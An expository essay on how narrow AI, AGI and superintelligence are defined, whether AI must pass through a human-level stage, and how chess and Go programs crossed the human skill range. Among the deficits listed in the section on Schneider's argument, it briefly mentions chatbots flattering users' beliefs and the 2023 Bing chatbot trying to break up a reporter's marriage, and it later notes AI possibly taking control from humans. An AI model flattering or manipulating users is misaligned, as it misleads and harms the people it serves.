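# Narrow AI, general AI and whether progress must pass through human-level generality

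## What narrow, general and human-level mean

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort systems into three kinds. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least as capable as a person across nearly all cognitive tasks. The term has that meaning below unless a source defines it differently. Superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. Many people also see these as stages. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a book that the think tank Antikythera published online, Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes the usual story as a long era of narrow AI, followed by a short-lived moment when machines match people, and then superintelligence.

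Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of narrow AI because it could only play chess. A current language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is harder to classify. It writes essays, translates and debugs code, and its developers did not build it for any one of these jobs, yet it can also fail at questions that most adults find easy. No example of superintelligence exists. It would be a single system that beats the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best negotiators at negotiation, and so on through nearly everything people do with their minds.

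Whether AI has to pass through human-level generality depends a lot on how that level is defined, and "AGI" has never had a settled meaning. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do work that would otherwise need human intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it in a looser sense, to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. This definition doesn't specify which tasks count or which people the machine is compared with.

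### Breadth and level

*Position: Levels of AGI*, an influential 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches the required performance. The paper places things that are not AI, such as calculator software, below the first level.

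| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
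| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the language models of September 2023 as "emerging". The models were already competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at mathematics or getting facts right. Morris and colleagues expect such unevenness and suggest that developers publish each model's mix of levels.

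The superhuman level is a little weaker than the usual idea of superintelligence, since a system that only slightly outperforms every person would qualify. The word "most" is a bigger difficulty, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They guess that the share will be very high but below 100%, and they offer no benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of competing AGI definitions, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further and that the scheme has no fixed procedure for revising the levels.

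The way task scores are combined also matters, especially for systems that do much better on some tasks than on others. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that generality only exists relative to a chosen distribution of tasks, and scores it either by average performance over tasks drawn from that distribution or by the level the system reaches on all but a small fraction of them. Suppose one system scores 0.6 on every task, while another scores 1.0 on half the tasks and 0.2 on the rest. Both average 0.6, but if the score is the level reached on at least 90% of tasks, the even system still gets 0.6 and the uneven one gets 0.2. The same test results could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI has reached the human level "overall", depending on which score is used.

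### Success across environments

An older approach drops the comparison with people altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that returns observations and rewards in response to those actions. The rewards define the goal, so chess is an environment that rewards winning. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program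 that describes it on a chosen reference computer. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ sets how much each environment counts. Every extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue is very unintelligent by this measure, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it. A crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher than Deep Blue, because it earns some reward in many simple environments.

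The environments must be weighted, since there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weighting also depends on the reference computer, because the length of the shortest program does, and changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, so long as the reference computer was simple. The original measure is maximised by AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that other choices of weights from the same family can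 bring AIXI's score as close as one likes to the minimum, and any computable agent's score as close as one likes to the maximum.

So the formula can rank agents by intelligence only after somebody picks the reference computer, and nobody has found a neutral way to pick it. It is still useful for the question of stages, because it gives an example of a scale of generality that is not built around humans, where the human level is one point among others. Legg and Hutter were not sure that this point would be high, since much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

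A third approach defines generality by the ability to learn new tasks. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan requires a general AI to be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which underlies his ARC-AGI puzzles, is also based on this ability.

### Which person, and matched in what sense

"Human-level" can mean as good as a person and no better, or at least as good as a person in everything. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls the first kind of system strict AGI. Most other definitions set only a minimum, so they also cover systems that far exceed human ability.

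If an AI's abilities improve at different speeds and planning is the last important one to reach the human level, the others may have been above that level for years by then. Under the floor definition, this system has just become AGI and is already superhuman at most of what it does, while under the strict definition it was never at the human level. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether AI had "skipped" the human stage.

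Definitions also differ in which people they compare AI with. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, distinguishes general systems that perform tasks at the average human level from systems that perform most tasks at human expert level and systems that perform roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. It notes that people have used "AGI" for all three. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place that definition at their "exceptional" level and the definitions of Legg and Shanahan lower, at "competent". Their superhuman level starts at a stricter standard still, the best person alive.

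The choice of definition can have commercial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) reports that Microsoft has special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and that since October 2025 an expert panel has to verify any such announcement.

No human being reaches expert level in every field. No one, for example, is at once a 90th-percentile surgeon, tax lawyer and translator of Finnish. A machine that met this standard would match a committee of specialists and surpass each member. Majumdar goes further, arguing that "human-level" has no definite reference point because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and because no agreed list of tasks exists on which to compare them. That seems too strong for single tasks, where one can name a population and report a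 percentile, but it is a fair objection to claims that AI has or has not reached the human level in general.

### The ground between narrow and general

Today's language models are clearly not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but few people think the models of 2023 matched humans in every area. Several authors have proposed categories for systems in between. Morris and colleagues, for example, define an "emerging" level for systems that have wide scope and perform most tasks about as well as an unskilled person.

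Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and divide it into six grades. A G.0 system has no ability. A G.1 system masters one task but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones. G.2 covers a family of related tasks with a shared structure, and G.3 covers several domains that call on different abilities. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. They place the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's driverless cars at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

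Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5 get the same generality grade, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its tools, could carry out longer sequences of actions and handle more objectives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record these differences on separate scales for autonomy, impact on the environment and complexity of goals. AlphaGo is near the bottom of the generality scale, even though it beat the best Go players in the world. The scale measures breadth, not how far above or below people a system is in each domain it covers.

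In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes an "adaptive" stage for systems that perform competitively on diverse tasks without humans specifying any hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training). Kriuk concedes that no such system exists yet.

Agüera y Arcas thinks AI became general when developers began training language models to predict text of every kind and found that the models could take on arbitrary tasks described in words. He compares this with the arrival of general-purpose computers in 1945, after which performance improved for a long time but there was no further threshold worth arguing about. Morris and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this argument, by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. They said that a general system must also perform well, and that a model that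 attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong is not general enough. The disagreement is partly about what "general" means. Even by Agüera y Arcas's definition, it remains an open question how a general system's abilities compare with a person's, and in what order they surpass human abilities.

### "Jagged"

AI's uneven abilities are usually called "jagged". Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) used the word in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on how AI affects knowledge workers, to describe the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem just as hard but that it cannot do. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "Jagged Intelligence", describing language models that solve complex mathematics problems yet fail some very easy ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked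 which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with coining the phrase. According to *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, the 2023 paper probably inspired him.

Both of these early uses referred to AI's unpredictability, because its abilities don't match people's expectations about which tasks go together. Melanie Mitchell observes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's skill at one thing is often a good guide to their skill at similar things, and that this isn't so with AI. The word now also has a stronger sense, which is the one that matters for the question of stages. In this sense, a capability profile (the pattern of a system's levels across different abilities) is jagged if it is far above the human level in some abilities and below it in others. A model can be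 jagged in Karpathy's sense without being far above people at anything.

Human abilities are uneven too. Almost everyone finds long multiplication hard, though a pocket calculator does it easily. Scientific American notes that AI looks uneven and people do not, partly because people use themselves as the standard. Unevenness in AI therefore needs explaining only where it is greater than the unevenness in people or follows a different pattern.

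### Three claims about the middle stage

The statement that AI will never really be "at human level" can mean at least three things.

The profile claim is that no AI will have a pattern of abilities like a typical human's. One could test it by giving people and AI systems the same broad set of tests and comparing their patterns of strengths and weaknesses. The claim gains support if each new generation of systems falls well outside the human pattern, and loses support if the mismatch keeps shrinking. A single system with an ordinary human profile would refute it. The result also depends on which abilities are tested. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic from the start, so the claim is close to certain and not very interesting if fast arithmetic counts as one of the abilities. It is more informative about AI if it holds for reasoning, learning and planning.

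The order claim is that AI will be far above people in consequential fields before it matches them in every field. A system that outclassed the world's best chemists but still couldn't do something ordinary that most adults can do would be good evidence for the claim. It would be evidence against the claim if AI matched people in every field while it was still not far ahead in any important one. Predicting the shapes of proteins is arguably a consequential field, though chess is not, and Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at it. If so, the claim already holds for AI as a whole, and the open question is whether it will hold for a single general system. The claim is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because one persistent weakness is enough to stop AI from matching people in every field. Which weakness remains matters a lot, and Morris and colleagues give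 the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

The level claim is that AI will move from below to above the human level overall with little time in between. In terms of the table above, this is the time between the first general system at the competent level and the first at the superhuman level. A gap of a few months would support the claim, while a gap of decades would refute it. Morris and colleagues suggest that progress may not be steady, because a system that acquires the ability to learn new skills may improve faster from then on. But the claim requires an overall score, so the problems with averages apply to it too. It also depends on where the human range begins, because the climb to the level of the best person alive is longer from beginner than from competent professional.

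One of these claims can be true while another is false. If an AI with a perfectly human-like profile went from the level of a child to beyond any genius within a month, the level claim would be true and the profile claim false. A jagged system might instead stay around the human average for thirty years, brilliant at some things and hopeless at others, in which case the profile claim would be true and the level claim false. The profile claim could also be true and the order claim false, if AI were far ahead of people only in things like chess and mental arithmetic and caught up with them everywhere else at about the same time.

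## The argument that AI need not pass through a human-like stage

Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues against what she calls the Standard View of how superintelligence will arrive. On this view, developers first build an AGI, which then improves its own software and produces better and better successors until one of them is superintelligent. Schneider shares the worry that people may get only one chance to control such a system. But she doesn't think AGI has to come first, if that means strict AGI, a system whose cognitive performance is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Her argument goes roughly like this:

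1. Language models are already general intelligences. They combine material from different senses and subjects and respond flexibly to new goals and situations, as people and many animals do.
2. They already far exceed people in some abilities.
3. They also have marked deficits that normal adults generally don't have.
4. Developers will try to fix the deficits, but they have no reason to weaken a superhuman ability just to satisfy a definition of AGI.
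5. So if these systems or their descendants overcome their deficits, they will be above people in some abilities and below them in none, without ever having matched a person ability for ability.
6. Strict AGI is therefore not a precondition of superintelligence.

Schneider calls an AI a savant system if it exceeds people in at least one ability but has marked deficits in others. She thinks today's language models are such systems, and she leaves open whether anything better will follow. AI might, for example, always be poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, and so never surpass people in everything.

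Her examples of superhuman ability are mostly about speed and breadth. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds and draw on much of the text on the internet, and no person can do either. The deficits she lists are made-up answers, a tendency to tell users what they already believe, biases from training data, and erratic behaviour, such as the Bing chatbot's attempt in 2023 to break up a reporter's marriage. Some of these look more like unreliability than missing abilities, and all come from models now at least two years old.

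A single ability that stays superhuman, such as fast arithmetic, is enough to rule out an exact match with human abilities, so the case against strict AGI doesn't depend on AI's deficits. That makes the conclusion very safe, but Schneider's examples don't establish the more interesting claim that AI is superhuman at reasoning or planning.

Strict AGI would require every superhuman ability to fall to the human level and every weaker one to rise to it, and nobody has a reason to aim for that. Developers do sometimes weaken their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, and training that improves one ability can damage another, but neither effect brings every ability to the human level.

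A model can also pass as human in a chat without having a human set of abilities. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. But a model that imitates a person's slow arithmetic can still calculate quickly when asked.

Other critics reject the premise that language models are general. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who argued in 2019 that statistical pattern recognition isn't enough for human-like generalisation, such as reliably combining familiar ideas in new ways. If they are right, the first general system may be something other than a language model. That wouldn't make strict AGI much more likely, because the new system would presumably still have a computer's speed and memory,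 and so would probably be superhuman at something from the start.

### When every ability is at least human

An AI whose skills develop at different rates will be far past the human level in some of them by the time the last one reaches it. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that this makes "human-level" a misleading term. It suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing, when most people would call the actual machine extremely superhuman.

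A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an AI has four abilities, scored so that a typical person gets 100 on each. It starts at 300 for recalling facts, 80 for writing, 40 for planning and 10 for learning on the job, and every score doubles each year. Its overall score is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, which penalises low scores more than an ordinary average does.

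| Years from the start | Recall | Writing | Planning | Learning | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 56 |
| 0.85 | 539 | 144 | 72 | 18 | 100 |
| 3.3 | 3,000 | 800 | 400 | 100 | 557 |

The overall score reaches the human level after about ten months. At that point the AI is more than five times as good as a person at recall and less than a fifth as good at learning. Learning reaches 100 two and a half years later, when the other three scores are about 3,000, 800 and 400. If AGI means at least human level in everything, it arrives then. Strict AGI never arrives, because the four scores are never all near 100 at the same time. If the overall score were an ordinary average, the AI would be above the human level from the start, since the four starting scores average 107.5.

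These results depend on the weakest ability improving no faster than the rest. If learning instead quadruples every year, perhaps because developers concentrate on the most obvious gap, it reaches 100 after about 1.7 years, when recall is near 950, writing near 250 and planning near 126. The geometric mean passes 100 after about eight months, so the time between "human-level overall" and "at least human in everything" falls from two and a half years to one. The AI's mix of abilities is still far from a person's at that point, but writing and planning are within a few multiples of the human level. How lopsided the first AGI will be therefore depends on whether the weakest abilities catch up, which Grace's argument doesn't settle.

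AI Impacts has suggested reading "human-level" as "competitive with a human", which would describe a machine that has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. In the example, this would fit the AI at ten months much better than at three years. Grace also points out that the term does not distinguish between two levels of cost. A machine that can do what people do at any price might come years before one that can do it for a human wage, and only the cheaper machine would matter much to the economy.

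### Scores without natural units

The units in this example are assumed for the sake of argument. Nobody knows what it would mean for an AI to score 80 for writing, or for that score to double. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the problem is more than a gap in current knowledge, so a better test would not solve it.

Lewis distinguishes three kinds of scale. On some, a higher number only means more of something. On others, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also stand for equal amounts. A few, such as temperature in kelvins, also have a true zero, so it makes sense to say "twice as much". If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. Lewis thinks nearly all measurements of AI are like this test, in that they can support the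 claim that one model is better than another, but not claims about how much better.

Lewis illustrates this with the time horizons published by METR, which tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time a task takes grows exponentially with its difficulty for people too, since a somewhat harder problem can take a weaker student many times as long. In that case, doubling horizons might reflect fairly steady progress.

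Part of the four-ability example survives this criticism. Suppose we square the learning score as a fraction of the human level, so that 10 becomes 1 and 100 stays at 100. Learning still reaches the human level after 3.3 years, so the date of "at least human in everything" doesn't change. But the geometric mean now starts at 31 rather than 56, and it passes 100 after about 1.3 years instead of 0.85. The date of "human-level overall" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

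Grace's claim that the other abilities would be *far* above human by then also needs restating, because "thirty times human" has no clear meaning. A safer claim is that the AI would consistently beat the best living person at recall, which only requires ranking their performance. Lewis allows a bit more than ranking. He says people can often tell that one gap is much larger than another, even when they can't put a number on either. For instance, they know that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States.

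### Familiar and strange intelligence

Even if every ability had proper units, somebody would still have to decide how much each one counts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel use this problem to defend a stronger thesis than Schneider's. They reject what they call the linear model of intelligence. A summary on Schwitzgebel's blog describes this as the idea that animals can be ranked by overall intelligence, from nematodes up through frogs, cats and apes to humans, with AI systems somewhere on the same line. The model places narrow AI below humans, AGI level with them and superintelligence above them.

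Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they deny that anyone can combine the results into a single score, because there are enormous numbers of possible goals and environments and no neutral way to sort them into types and weight them. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an equally plausible model that gives it a very different score. People also look less general than they think they are. They can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail at once in the deep sea.

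Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to Schneider's argument. They say that if intelligence lay on one line, an AI going from below humans to above them would have to pass through the human level. It could do so without having a human pattern of abilities, just as hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. So the failure of strict AGI wouldn't, on its own, show that AI can skip the human level. But they also claim that the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

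Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the usual stages with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, regardless of how advanced it is. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Strange intelligence departs from these patterns. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities and to make bizarre mistakes even in fields where it excels.

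*Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), an earlier post by Schwitzgebel, offers a reason to expect this. The world is too complicated for any limited mind to deal with in full, so every mind relies on simplified models and shortcuts. There is rarely a single best set of shortcuts, and a mind built differently will probably use different ones, which will fail in different places. A driverless car may misjudge the movement of a bus in a way no human driver would. People fall for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and that might look remarkably stupid to an AI.

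Experiments with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, offer some support for this argument. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the data that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a ridiculous error doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. They also argue that a high IQ test score doesn't show that a system has it, because such scores may go along with a broader set of abilities in people, but that link need not hold for AI.

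This is a good argument against reading too much into single tests, but it is less convincing as an argument against ranking AI and people at all. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that approaches in the tradition of Legg and Hutter allow an AI to be radically non-human and still comparable with people in reasoning, planning or learning. A system that is ahead on every dimension also ranks higher however the dimensions are weighted. In the four-ability example, the choice of weights matters from when recall first passes 100 until learning does. If recall had also been doubling before the start, this period lasts about five years. Afterwards, every weighting puts the AI above a person. Weights would also matter less if abilities tended to rise and fall together, and whether they do is a statistical question about how real models score.

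Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that the example works only because somebody chose four abilities. On a fuller list, which might include grasping objects with five fingers or responding to emotional cues, AI might never lead on every dimension. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, and they think savant systems are much more likely than superintelligence. This prediction doesn't follow from the impossibility of a single scale. Without agreed weights, it is unclear when an AI has reached the human stage, but that is no reason to think an AI couldn't pass it and surpass people in everything they care about.

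### What an AI could actually skip

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Anything that does so is also at least as good as people in virtually all domains, which makes it an AGI in the usual sense, provided both definitions allow the same few exceptions. AI therefore can't reach superintelligence without also reaching AGI.

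The time between AGI and superintelligence could disappear. If learning stayed at 10 for seven years while the other three abilities kept doubling, recall would reach 38,400, writing 10,240 and planning 5,120. If a breakthrough then lifted learning from 10 to 1,000 within a month, the AI would go from below human level in an important respect to at least ten times human level in every respect, so the first AGI would be superintelligent almost immediately.

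With steady doubling, by contrast, learning would take over three years to rise from 100 to 1,000. Schneider's argument is about the pattern of abilities and is consistent with both outcomes, so it doesn't support the level claim. The length of the interval depends on how fast the last few weaknesses disappear.

Also, few forecasters seem to have strict AGI in mind as a milestone. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind that describes AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In *Superhuman?* (2024), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, described the version he thought worth forecasting as a machine that beats people at every possible task. Even the older term "par-human", as defined in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, means better than people at some things and worse at others.

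Schneider attributes the strict notion to several well-known writers, including Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. But the Bostrom passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote describes a machine roughly matching people in *general* intellectual ability, which doesn't require the same pattern of abilities. Goertzel says explicitly that AGI isn't tied to any particular human characteristics. So it's doubtful that anyone's forecast depends on AGI in Schneider's strict sense.

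Her best reply is probably that the idea does harm even if nobody puts it in a definition. People who expect a machine that thinks much as they do to arrive before anything more powerful may see a strange and uneven system and conclude that the important developments are still a long way off. This is plausible, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat the warning, but it concerns what people imagine and doesn't affect the forecasters' definitions.

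### If human-level AI is already here

A more direct challenge to the idea of a skipped stage is the claim that AI has already reached it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it has in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. According to Johnson's account, they look for breadth, meaning ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual person has either, or a human-like way of thinking, since the human brain is only one possible design.

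Chen and colleagues then assess the evidence in three increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is about what a Turing test requires. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They judge that the leading models of early 2026 met the first two tiers, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports a similar suggestion by Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. She noted that Anthropic's model Claude can write code about as well as the company's top engineers.

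If this is right, AI is following the usual order, with general intelligence first and superintelligence, if it comes, afterwards. Yet Schneider can accept almost all of the evidence. She too holds that language models are general intelligences, and the systems that Chen and colleagues describe aren't strict AGIs. They also don't clearly meet a definition that requires at least human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, since Chen and colleagues reject that kind of universality as a requirement. The two sides mostly disagree about which milestone should be called AGI.

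Those who think the name premature have some good replies. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that GPT-5 was still less general in its reasoning than a human child. They think the model had probably memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, while a child relies on fewer, deeper ones. They admit that the answer depends on what one means by the question. Another objection is that behaviour is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. When a person does well in an exam, we already know a good deal about what kind of mind produced the answers and what else it can do. A language model produces its answers differently, so it may not have the other abilities we would expect of a person with the same score.

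Chen and colleagues' general answer is that critics hold machines to standards that people would fail. Models make things up, but people also have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. These comparisons are a fair reply to any single objection but a weaker one to several combined, because a model can share each of its failings with some person and still have a set of failings that no one person has. Whether that set matters depends on which failings are in it, not on what we call the model.

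For many practical purposes, whether an AI counts as AGI matters less than whether it can speed up research, replace large numbers of workers or threaten to take control from humans. None of these obviously requires it to match people in everything. An AI with poor judgement about which ideas are promising might make up for it by testing all of them. It could automate 80% of jobs and transform the economy while failing at the other 20%. An AI's weakness in some ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability. This has limits, because the part of a research project that still needs a person will eventually delay the rest. But the AI would be so useful for research because of its superhuman abilities, which a strict definition of AGI leaves out. An AI that was only as good as one human researcher, and just as slow and expensive, would speed up progress about as much as hiring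 one more person.

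## Chess and Go: how programs crossed the range of human skill

Schneider's argument leaves open how long AI will spend near the human level. Board games offer some evidence, because people and programs have ratings on similar scales, and programs have already gone from beginner level to well above the world champion.

### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

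$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points above has an expected score of 0.91, ten times the opponent's. Players gain points when they score more than expected and lose points when they score less.

In Lewis's terms, Elo is like degrees Celsius because a 200-point gap predicts the same score among beginners as among grandmasters, and the scale has no true zero. The formula also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. Some Go programs violate this assumption badly.

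### Is the human range wide or narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have argued that human intelligence takes up only a small part of the scale of possible intelligence. Yudkowsky draws a line from a mouse through a chimpanzee to the village idiot and Einstein, with the last two almost at the same point. People's brains are much the same size and design, while a machine could differ from us far more than we differ from each other. An AI that reached the level of an ordinary person might therefore pass Einstein soon afterwards, in line with the level claim.

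Katja Grace, in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), used the history of computer chess to argue against this view. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner to world champion, beating better and better players along the way. Grace dated this progress in more detail in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program from 1957 had a rating of about 800, typical of a human beginner. Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, 49 years later, which was above both Garry Kasparov's rating at the time (2,851) and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 (Magnus Carlsen's 2,882).

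Both ends of this period are a little uncertain. The 1957 rating comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to give a source for it. If the period ends with Deep Blue beating Kasparov in 1997, it lasted 40 years. But that match had only six games, and AI Impacts points out that winning it doesn't show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating.

The human range in chess covers about 2,080 points on the Elo scale, from 800 for a beginner to Carlsen's record of 2,882. The best program of July 2020 was rated 3,558, 676 points above that record, so the human range made up about three quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best player of any kind. That share will shrink if programs keep improving, and AI Impacts knows of no upper limit. Programs gained points at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human players, roughly 43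 a year from 1957 to 2006 and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. These figures are rough, partly because the later ratings come largely from games between machines.

The level claim is about a shorter stretch, from competent to superhuman, which programs crossed faster. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* plots the yearly winners on a Swedish list of chess computers. The 1984 winner had 1,631 points, slightly more than an average player's 1,500, and the 2005 winner was already better than any person. Programs therefore took about two decades to cross this stretch, or somewhat longer counting the stronger research machines that already existed in 1984.

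Go has a similar history. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. A new version then won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version would have won more than half. Crossing the human range therefore took over 30 years. The last part, from strong amateur to top professional level, was much quicker, since a program called Zen was as good as a strong amateur by 2011.

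Some of that rapid late progress came from hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects public games between leading programs and people, with the caveat that the programs ran on very different machines. Programs at one event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in its October 2015 match.

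The time programs took to cross the human range has varied in other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for draughts, about 20 for the video game StarCraft, and only three for labelling photographs in the ImageNet collection. The ImageNet figure covers the range from an untrained person to a trained one, which is much narrower than the range from a beginner to a world champion.

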